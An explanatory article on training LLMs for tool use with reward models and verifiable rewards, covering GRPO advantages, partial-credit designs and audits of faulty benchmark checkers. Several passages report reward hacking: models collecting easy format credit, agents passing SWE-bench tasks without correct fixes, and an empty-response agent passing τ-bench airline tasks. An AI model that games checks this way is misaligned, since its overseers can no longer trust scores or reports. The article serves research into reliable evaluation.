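Half the data gave a better average than all of it, but the advantage comes entirely from API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues (see the last column, calculated from the published scores). Fine-tuning on unselected data made the model worse there, and filtering prevented most of the harm. On the other four benchmarks, a random half did just as well. The scores therefore helped remove examples that damaged an existing skill, but there is little sign that they picked out examples that taught more.

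### A critic that compares two responses

Li and colleagues first trained a model to predict the rule's score for one response at a time. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. For example, if 60 per cent of the training responses have a score of 1, a model that always predicts 1 is right 60 per cent of the time, even if it can't distinguish good calls from bad ones.

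ToolRM (Qwen) is trained on pairs of responses. The model reads the conversation and both responses, writes an evaluation of each and names the better one. The order of the responses is random, so each position is correct equally often and the model can't improve by learning which scores are common. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the model names the response with the higher rule score and 0 otherwise. The model thus learns from a verifiable reward, though it is meant to judge calls that don't have one.

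To obtain the pairs, Li and colleagues had five models respond to requests from seven public datasets. They dropped requests that every model answered perfectly, because there was nothing to compare, and requests that no model answered perfectly, because the reference might be wrong. From the remaining responses they selected 30,000 pairs, balancing the sources and the size of the gap between the two scores and prioritizing tasks with many calls and arguments. Choosing the pairs at random instead lowered accuracy on their benchmark by 4.6 points. Using 40,000 pairs, which made the tasks simpler on average, also lowered accuracy, but by less.

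The two responses in a preference pair only need different scores, so the preferred one can also be wrong. The gift-card refund, which scores 0.5, would be preferred to a call to an unrelated tool, which scores 0. The comparison is sensible, but the model learns from it only which mistake is closer to the reference.

### What the benchmark scores mean

Li and colleagues considered FC-RewardBench's wrong calls too easy for strong models and its single-turn tasks too narrow. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs, some from multi-turn tasks. The mistakes come from seven of the best function-calling models. None of the training pairs come from BFCL.

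A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. Li and colleagues therefore present each pair in both orders and give the judge credit only if it is right both times. A judge that guesses at random succeeds on about 25 per cent of the pairs, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. Models like ToolRM (IBM) give each response a numerical score that doesn't depend on order. Each pair therefore needs only one comparison, and random guessing succeeds about 50 per cent of the time.

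| Model | Expected from guessing | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained as a judge | 25 | 57.59 | 33.54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 25 | 64.23 | 41.01 |
| ToolRM (Qwen), based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25 | 71.87 | 52.12 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scores each response | 50 | 71.17 | 61.21 |

InternLM2-7B-Reward, trained on 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, code and mathematics, was the best earlier reward model. On multi-turn pairs it scores 61 per cent and ToolRM (Qwen) scores 52, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for ToolRM (Qwen) counts only pairs it judges correctly in both orders. It may judge the other 48 per cent correctly in one order or in neither, so its accuracy over individual judgements is between 52 and 76 per cent. The multi-turn figures therefore can't show which model is better. Over all pairs,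 the same calculation gives 72 to 86 per cent for ToolRM (Qwen), which puts it at least slightly ahead.

The gain from training is also ambiguous. An untrained judge fails an item if its verdict changes with the order of the responses, even if it can often distinguish them. Some of the rise from 34 to 52 per cent may therefore come from greater consistency, which is useful, rather than from a better ability to distinguish good tool use from bad.

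In practice, the trained judge's advantage over an untrained one was smaller than the benchmark suggests. Li and colleagues used both judges for best-of-n selection on 823 tasks from ACEBench, another test of tool use. With 16 attempts per task, the trained judge's selections scored 1.3 points higher than the untrained judge's and 3.2 points higher than a single attempt. They also had each judge critique the original model's calls, which the model then revised. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points with the trained judge's critiques and by 9.4 with the untrained judge's. The trained judge used an average of 1,111 tokens, compared with 3,211 for the untrained judge.

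### Scoring each call in a trajectory

A task with several calls needs a different kind of label, because a wrong final answer can follow a good search. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the paternal grandfather of a French nobleman. The model sensibly searches for the man's father and finds his name, but then gives it as the answer. A reward based only on the answer penalises the search along with the mistake.

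The Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) scores each tool call separately. To make the training labels, the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search tool and then reviewed its own trajectories. It marked each call 0 or 1 for necessity (whether the call brought the task closer to completion) and 0 or 1 for quality (whether the query was well chosen). The label is the product of the two marks, so it is 1 only when both are 1. TRM, which has 3 billion parameters, learned from 10,000 such trajectories to predict the label after each tool response.

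These labels come from an LLM judge, so they are automatic but not verifiable in the way a schema check or a database comparison is. People who reviewed 100 trajectories found 89 per cent of the labels correct for both necessity and quality. When a committee of three language models checked the quality labels, the figure was lower, at 75 per cent.

Ma and colleagues tested TRM by generating up to five trajectories for each question and choosing the one with the highest product of scores, including a score for the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, accuracy rose from 24.5 to 32.9 per cent. Taking the most frequent answer gave 25.3 per cent, and a perfect selector would have reached 37.5. On a similar dataset that TRM had not trained on, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 17.7 per cent, and a perfect selector would have reached 20.3. A TRM with 7 billion parameters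 did worse than the one with 3 billion on both datasets, possibly because it overfitted the 10,000 training examples.

TRM's scores can also supplement the reward for a correct answer during reinforcement learning. Adding them raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points on seven question-answering benchmarks, depending on the model and algorithm, and by 1.5 to 2.2 points on mathematics with a code tool.

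The definition of a good call matters a great deal for this use. With the 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent when only the answer earned a reward and 34.9 per cent with both the quality and necessity marks. Rewarding quality without necessity lowered it to 31.1 per cent. The model made almost four searches per question instead of fewer than three, because every well-worded query earned a reward whether or not it was needed. Rewarding necessity without quality gave 32.3 per cent.

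Ma and colleagues also compared TRM with AgentPRM, which labels a call according to whether it can eventually lead to a correct answer. This labelling doesn't need a judge to assess the call, but the trained model reached only 31.9 per cent. The label can be misleading because the model may misread the result of a necessary search and answer wrongly, or answer correctly after a pointless one.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines references and judges to build a test of 984 pairs of single steps. For some tasks, a model sees the correct history up to one step and writes the next call. If a rule finds that the call differs in substance from the reference, the two form a pair. For other tasks, the model attempts the whole task. If the attempt fails an outcome check, a language model reads it alongside the reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a correction.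 Three further models vote on every pair. In a random sample of 100 pairs that passed the vote, people agreed with 96 per cent of the labels.

Li, Yao and colleagues also found that using a model that scored below 50 per cent on ToolPRMBench for best-of-8 selection often gave lower accuracy than using no scorer.

### Correctness or resemblance to the reference

The strongest evidence that training teaches reward models more than resemblance comes from tasks outside the training data. Li, Yao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in three ways on pairs from two benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox, and tested each version on those and two others. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

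| Training of the judge | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA (unseen) | ToolTalk (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 |
| Imitation of the correct label | 47.7 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 |
| Imitation of reasoning and label | 57.7 | 83.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| GRPO, with a reward for the correct label | 86.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 |

Imitation and GRPO used the same kind of labels but had opposite effects on unseen benchmarks. Imitation improved the judge on familiar tools but made it worse on GTA, where it fell below chance when trained on labels alone. GRPO improved it everywhere. This suggests that a judge can learn habits that work for one set of tools and fail on another, and that the training method affects how much this happens, though the evidence comes from one experiment with one base model.

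GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 44 and 46 per cent on the BFCL pairs, although both were among the three models that voted on the labels. Both still beat the GRPO judge on the two unseen benchmarks, though GPT-5's lead on GTA was under 3 points. One BFCL pair suggests a reason. The user wants to copy files, and the wrong call gives a path, but the tool accepts only names in the current directory, so the right step is to change directory first. A judge can learn this fact about one particular file system from other BFCL pairs. Learning it makes the judge more accurate on BFCL but is little evidence that it can judge new tools.

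Li and colleagues make a similar argument for ToolRM (Qwen). Its training labels came from matching calls, while BFCL marks multi-turn tasks by state and results, so improvement on multi-turn pairs suggests that the model did not simply overfit to the matching rule. This is reasonable evidence because the rejected turns did fail. But the preferred response in each pair is the reference solution's list of calls, so a judge that had only learned what references look like could also do well.

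ToolRM (IBM) has the same difficulty, but more severely. Its five benchmarks outside BFCL count a response as correct only if its calls match the reference exactly, and the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench come from outputs that differed from the reference. By Agarwal and colleagues' published counts, 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls (73 per cent) come from models that also produced mistakes for ToolRM's training data, including 687 from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

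When ToolRM (IBM) chose among 32 responses from Qwen3-1.7B on BFCL's single-turn tasks, errors fell from 742 to 573, and wrong argument values fell from 321 to 231. A scorer that had learned only what a reference generally looks like would probably not have corrected so many values. But cases where the model called a tool although none was suitable rose from 185 to 210. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the scorer tends to favour a call even when no tool is suitable, which does look like a habit. Only 10,000 of its 180,000 training pairs cover requests where the system can't respond properly, and a shortage of such examples in TOUMAII had a similar effect.

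A more informative test would pair an unusual but correct call with a conventional but wrong one. For the loaded die, the correct call could be `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` and the wrong one `n=20, k=5, p=0.1667`, which looks much more like the reference. FC-RewardBench takes its correct calls from BFCL's answers, so it can't show which of these two a reward model would prefer.

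## What happens when the checks serve directly as rewards?

Reinforcement learning can use the verifier's score directly as the reward, without preference pairs or a reward model. But one score is hard to interpret alone. A reward of 0.79 is good if the model's other attempts at the same request scored 0, and poor if they scored 1. GRPO, which most of the experiments below use, therefore compares each attempt with others at the same request.

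### Four attempts at one refund

For each request, the model writes $n$ responses and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_n$. Qian and colleagues, who used GRPO to train the ToolRL models, state the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

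A little algebra turns the numerator into a set of comparisons:

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_i - r_j)$$

This is the average margin by which response $i$ beats or loses to the responses in its group. With a pass-or-fail verifier, every pass is preferred to every failure, and two passes tie.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to refund order 118, and only one is right. Exact match gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.58.

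Under ToolRL's partial credit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the right refund gets 1. A refund to a gift card and a refund of order 181 each get 0.79, because one of their two values is wrong. The fourth attempt has neither the required markers nor a call and gets 0. The advantages are 0.93, 0.38, 0.38 and −1.69. Both wrong refunds score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely.

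The effect of partial credit depends on the other attempts in the group.

| The four attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong, by exact match | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One right, two near misses, one unusable | 1, 0.79, 0.79, 0 | 0.93, 0.38, 0.38, −1.69 |
| One right, three near misses | 1, 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Three near misses, one unusable | 0.79, 0.79, 0.79, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
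| All equally good or bad | any equal rewards | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every wrong attempt is a near miss, partial credit gives the same advantages as exact match, so GRPO automatically becomes stricter as the model stops writing unusable replies. In the fourth row, exact match would give all four attempts zero, and the model would learn nothing. With partial credit, it learns to write proper calls, but they are still wrong.

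The size of the update is also limited. If $\rho_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a response with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the response is 1.2 times as likely as before. Training code usually computes the ratio for each token, and every token in a response shares the same advantage. If all four attempts begin with the same lookup of order 118, their effects on that lookup's probability roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

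### Groups with nothing to compare

Attempts at the same request often all receive the same reward. If a model gets a request right with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts receive the same reward is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For four attempts, that is 12.5 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, but 66 per cent when it is 0.9 and 81 per cent when it is 0.05. The model therefore learns almost nothing from requests that are too easy or too hard, though they still use computing time.

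In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) ran a small experiment in which a model with a calculator had to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The reward depended only on the final answer. One of the algorithms they used, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that discards any group whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and it discarded 60.7 per cent of the groups. The model's success rate with a single attempt rose from 35.8 per cent after imitation to 66.0 per cent.

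Ordinary GRPO reached 44.8 per cent before the run broke down after about 30 steps. Xu and Wang blame the uninformative groups it kept and the division by an unstable standard deviation. A group with exactly equal rewards has zero advantages, so its rewards contribute no gradient. Nearly equal rewards are more dangerous because the division magnifies small differences. For example, rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. But the GRPO and DAPO runs also had very different clipping limits (0.001 for GRPO, 0.2 and 0.28 for DAPO), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding groups.

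The gains were much smaller when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved at least once rose only from 73.7 to 76.6 per cent. Training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. This is expected from learning within groups, since a problem that the model never gets right produces no pass to reinforce.

### Strict rewards and partial credit

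Using the checks as rewards improved tool use, whether the reward was all-or-nothing or gave partial credit. Zhang and colleagues trained Tool-N1 with an all-or-nothing reward, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 84.82 per cent on BFCL's single-turn questions, slightly above GPT-4o's 83.97. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 76.95 in the same comparison (67.54 in another of their tables). Qian and colleagues gave partial credit and raised the same base model from 41.97 to 58.38 on BFCL's overall score, which also covers multi-turn tasks.

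Results differ on how far reinforcement learning beats imitation. In the ToolRL experiments, imitating the 4,000 stored answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 36.53, below its score before training. Imitation did much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On 5,518 examples, imitating another model's reasoning and calls gave 82.71 per cent, compared with 83.24 per cent for reinforcement learning.

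They also reached opposite conclusions about partial credit. Zhang and colleagues compared four rewards on the 7-billion model:

| Reward in the Tool-N1 experiment | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if format and call are right, otherwise 0 | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| Also 0.2 for the right format alone | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Also 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for the tool name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
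| 1 for a right call, with no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

They attribute the drop to models collecting the easy credit without getting the whole call right.

Qian and colleagues started from their detailed score and merged its parts step by step. The figures are overall BFCL accuracy.

| Credit for correctness in the ToolRL experiment | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
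|---|---|---|---|
| For each matching name, key and value | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| For a full set of names, a full set of keys and each value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| For a full set of names and a fully correct set of arguments | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Only if everything matches | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Differences in model size and the amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Tool-N1 used about 70,000 training examples, compared with ToolRL's 4,000, and the model in its ablation was larger. A stronger model gets more calls entirely right, so it receives a strict reward more often. Zhang and colleagues found that their strict reward did little for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the ToolRL experiment, partial credit added 9.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 1.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family.

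The two teams also gave partial credit for different things. Tool-N1's variants rewarded the format and the tool name, which models easily get right, but not individual arguments, whereas ToolRL rewards each correct argument value. Even ToolRL's strictest version awards a separate point for format, so it differs slightly from the Tool-N1 reward.

The benchmarks also test different things. Switching from the most detailed reward to the strictest barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on non-live calls (77.96 to 76.44), but lowered its irrelevance detection score from 56.44 to 12.24. Most of the loss came from calling tools when none was suitable, which the Tool-N1 average doesn't measure. For the Llama model, the same switch hardly changed the irrelevance score but lowered accuracy on non-live calls from 74.38 to 52.00.

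### A test on the same model and data

*MATCH* provides a fairer comparison by using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ToolRL's 4,000 examples throughout. It also introduces a gated reward, which gives nothing to a call with the wrong tool name. The right name earns 0.4, a correct set of keys adds 0.3, and correct values for all the keys add another 0.3. A small separate term rewards the format.

The gate addresses a flaw in ToolRL's formula, which can give most of the points to a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the shop also had a tool `cancel_order` that took an order number and a method. Calling it with 118 and "original_card" would match both keys and both values of the reference refund, so it would earn three of the four possible points, as many as the gift-card refund. The gated reward gives this call zero because the tool name is wrong.

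The study tested each reward on all the examples and on a changing selection of them. The selection favours requests that are about average in difficulty for the model at that stage, judged by its recent rewards, and also includes some of the hardest.

| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, selected | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
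| ToolRL's partial credit | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The untrained model scored 62.48 on API-Bank and 41.97 on BFCL. With all the examples, partial credit beat the strict reward by almost 4 points on both benchmarks, so the larger model alone can't explain Tool-N1's result. Selecting requests of middling difficulty narrowed the gap to 0.5 points on API-Bank and 2.7 on BFCL. This makes sense because such requests produce more groups with both passes and failures, which is where a strict reward works. Judging by the three studies together, partial credit seems to matter most when fully correct calls are scarce, but confirming this would require a test with Tool-N1's larger dataset.

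The gate doesn't fix other weaknesses. The gift-card refund still scores 0.7. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0, its advantage is 0.27, so training reinforces it. The reward also doesn't penalize extra calls.

Some differences between rewards are also small compared with the effect of minor settings. Changing only the weights of the gated reward made API-Bank accuracy vary between 69.32 and 72.50. With selected examples, rewarding the tool name alone gave 64.15, close to the strict reward's 64.82.

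The reward can also change during training, as it does in Tool-Zero. Qian and colleagues tried shifting weight from format to correctness. A gradual shift raised the overall BFCL scores of the two 3-billion-parameter models by 0.8 and 2.8 points but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 0.5 points. An abrupt switch after 30 steps lowered all three scores by 2.3 to 7.4 points.

### Rewards for calling a tool

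If a model rarely uses its tools, an obvious remedy is to reward it for calling them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models that answer questions about images. The models' only tool crops and enlarges part of an image. The standard reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A variant added 0.1 if the answer was correct and the model had used the tool.

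A tool call was counted as helpful if the model answered correctly with the tool but not without it, and as harmful if the model answered correctly only without it. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no previous training with the tool, the bonus increased helpful and harmful calls alike. The model called the tool more often on questions it could already answer as well as on those it couldn't, and its success after calling on the latter improved only modestly. For Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained with the tool, the bonus changed little.

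The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why such a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct and two of them used the tool. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model would have learned nothing from this group without the bonus, but now it learns a strong preference for calling the tool on a question it can answer without help.

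The bonus targeted a real problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues inspected questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training with the standard reward. They judged that the model should have called the tool in 82 of 100 failures without a call. But more calls alone wouldn't fix most of the 99 failures they inspected in which the model did call the tool. It cropped the wrong area in 52 of them, and in another 37 it answered wrongly even though the crop showed what was needed.

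A penalty on the number of calls can cause the opposite problem by teaching a model to skip calls it needs. OTC, a 2025 method that *MATCH* mentions in its overview, adds a penalty meant to make tool use more efficient. If the shop simply deducted 0.05 for each call, a model that looked up order 118 before refunding it would earn 0.90, and one that skipped the lookup would earn 0.95. In a group with two of each, the attempts with the lookup would get −1 and those without it +1. A penalty is safer when the verifier can identify which calls were unnecessary.

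Rewarding longer reasoning can also lower performance. Qian and colleagues added a reward that grew with the length of the model's reasoning, up to a target. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 46.20 to 33.23, and its irrelevance detection score fell from 56.44 to 4.52. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall score fell by 4 points, while the Llama model's rose by 0.9.

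### Stored calls and live tools

Tool-N1 and ToolRL split recorded conversations into single steps, give the model the history up to one step, and compare its next tool call with the recorded one. No tool has to run, so training takes fewer resources and is repeatable. But because the history always comes from the recording, the model gets no training in recovering from its own earlier mistakes, such as looking up the wrong order.

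This may be one reason multi-turn results stayed low. After ToolRL training, the three smaller models scored below 4 per cent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.12 per cent. *MATCH* repeated the 7-billion run and got 11.25 per cent. Davinci-Tool, which learned from complete trajectories in working environments, reached 62.8 per cent, though it started at 30.4.

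Training on stored calls can still carry over to live tools. Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, whose questions each require several facts. Accuracy rose from 20.8 to 44.0 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.6 to 72.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. The scores are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests that the test has 125 questions, so the larger model probably answered three more correctly.

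In *SpaceTools*, Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) argue for training with live tools. They trained a vision model to answer spatial questions and guide a robot, using tools that locate objects, estimate depth and plan grasps. In their view, precomputed tool outputs prevent a model from learning to use tools interactively, because a tool's output should depend on the model's query. Real outputs also expose the model to the tools' errors. The drawback is that they had to build a separate platform, Toolshed, to run these demanding tools fast enough for training.

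Live training with many tools also makes successes rare at first. Chen, Uy and colleagues report that starting reinforcement learning with all the tools gives a weak signal because there are too many combinations to explore. They therefore trained a model with GRPO on a single pointing tool, and combined its demonstrations with successful ones from a stronger model that used all the tools. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the combined demonstrations, and continued its training with GRPO on all the tools. A separate reward for format made no measurable difference, perhaps because the model had already learned the format through imitation.

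The resulting model beat ordinary imitation by 12 points and ordinary reinforcement learning by 16 on RoboSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning. Those margins appear to be measured against versions trained without tools, which scored 58 and 54, so they combine the effects of the tools and the two-stage training. They can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from running the tools live.

A similar caution applies to the image-cropping experiment, which also ran its tool during training, because a higher score after such training can come largely from skills that don't involve the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested each model with and without the tool as training progressed. Changes in the tool's contribution made up only 30 per cent of the total change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL, and the rest came from changes in how well the models answered without it.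 When they removed the tool from training, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4 per cent without the tool, compared with 63.6 for the version trained with it. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 67.8 and 68.1.

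## How often are the automatic labels wrong, and what does that do to training?

Reinforcement learning makes whatever passes the verifier more common, including responses that should have failed. Most published error rates for verifiers come from benchmarks, because people read the trajectories when a score surprises them. Training environments use the same kinds of checks, so their errors probably have the same causes, even if the exact rates differ.

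### Wrong responses that pass

One way to measure false positives is to submit something that is certainly wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* with an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never answers also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too.

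Empty responses help no customer, so the check's false-positive rate for them is 38 per cent. The rate should be much lower for an agent that books the wrong flights, because a wrong booking changes the database. A verifier's false-positive rate therefore depends on which mistakes a model makes.

Text matching lets other mistakes through. A search for a required string can accept a reply that puts "not" in front of the answer, and it will accept one that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in string matching cause performance to be overestimated by 5.2 per cent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. Incomplete tests have a similar effect in programming. Earlier work they cite found that agents could pass 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, without a correct fix.

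### Right responses that fail

People usually measure false negatives by rereading the failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on.

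Of the 150 failures, 16 were successes that the checker had rejected, or 10.7 per cent. Another 7 came from broken tasks that the agent could not have completed, and 5 remained unclear. The benchmarks differed in both the number and the cause of the errors:

| Benchmark | What the check examines | Failures reviewed | Successes rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
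| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

On WebArena, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. OSWorld's checkers failed to recognize valid alternative solutions, and one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into dead search engines and human-verification pages.

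Reviewers found no wrong labels in WorkArena, which suggests that checking database records is more reliable than matching answers. But they reviewed only 24 failures, so the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

These percentages are shares of recorded failures, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that the verifier fails. Suppose a verifier passes 30 of 100 attempts, and 10.7 per cent of the 70 failures, or about 7.5 attempts, were correct. If all 30 passes were also correct, the verifier failed 7.5 of 37.5 correct attempts, a false-negative rate of 20 per cent.

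*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared automatic grading with human grading on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 trajectories from web agents. Success rates from the benchmarks' own rules differed from the human-graded rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for a method that used GPT-4o as a judge. But the rules had very high precision, meaning that the runs they passed had nearly always succeeded.

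Many false negatives come from formatting. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that about 134 of the 229 WebArena tasks it reviewed had faults, 75 in the annotations and 59 in the evaluation. Some checks required an exact match even though the agent had not been told to return only the answer, so a correct answer inside a sentence failed. *WebChoreArena* puts the highest achievable score at around 80 per cent because of these faults. Other answer keys were wrong, such as one that *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected from 24 orders to 21.

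BFCL's lists of acceptable values can make the answer key ambiguous. *Switchcraft* points out that a correct value that is itself a list of lists has the same shape as a list of alternative flat answers. *Forethought* (2026) describes other labeling problems in BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where a model reaches the right state by another valid path or does some setup that the reference omits. Three annotators spent about 89 hours on its review, but they may have helped develop the system under test, and *Forethought* doesn't report how many verdicts they changed.

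*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, replaced substring searches with comparisons that account for the type of value, and checked the underlying data for tasks that change it. These repairs reduced false negatives by about 11 per cent for the one agent tested.

Reviews that look only at failures can't detect false positives, so their corrections can only raise a score. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) also reviews only failures, but it publishes the raw and corrected scores side by side. For training, checking the successes matters at least as much, because the model learns to repeat those responses.

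### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

A wrong reference solution can cause both kinds of error in the same task. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer's flight has been delayed. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither. Yet the reference solution sends a $150 certificate, so the check fails a model that follows the policy and passes one that breaks it by sending that certificate. In another task, the customer wants to move several flights and charge the difference to a particular card, but the reference solution contains no actions, so the check passes a model that does nothing and fails one that makes the requested changes.

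Both cases come from *SABER*, in which Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task. They estimate that the faults capped scores at about 70 per cent for airline tasks and 92 per cent for retail tasks. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. The retail faults remained even though Yao and colleagues had run each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguity.

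Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some keys have values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger's details. Princeton HAL now offers a cleaned set of the other 26 tasks. Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, has also adopted corrections from Amazon's audit and other outside contributors.

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original and corrected tasks. The scores are averages of three runs, in per cent.

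| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |

On the original airline tasks, the models are within 6 points of one another and GPT-5 is last. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 is first and leads Qwen3 by 20 points. Part of the increase in scores comes from clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Still, anyone choosing between these models by their original scores would probably have chosen badly.

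Automatically generated tasks can still contain errors. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in the same style, replays every stored solution to check that it runs, but human reviewers then found that 101 of its 580 tasks (17 per cent) needed correction.

### Faulty tests in programming

The most thorough audits are of SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the model a description of a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check the edited code. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024.

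OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems. That is 16 per cent of the whole set, even if all the others are sound.

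In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

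OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

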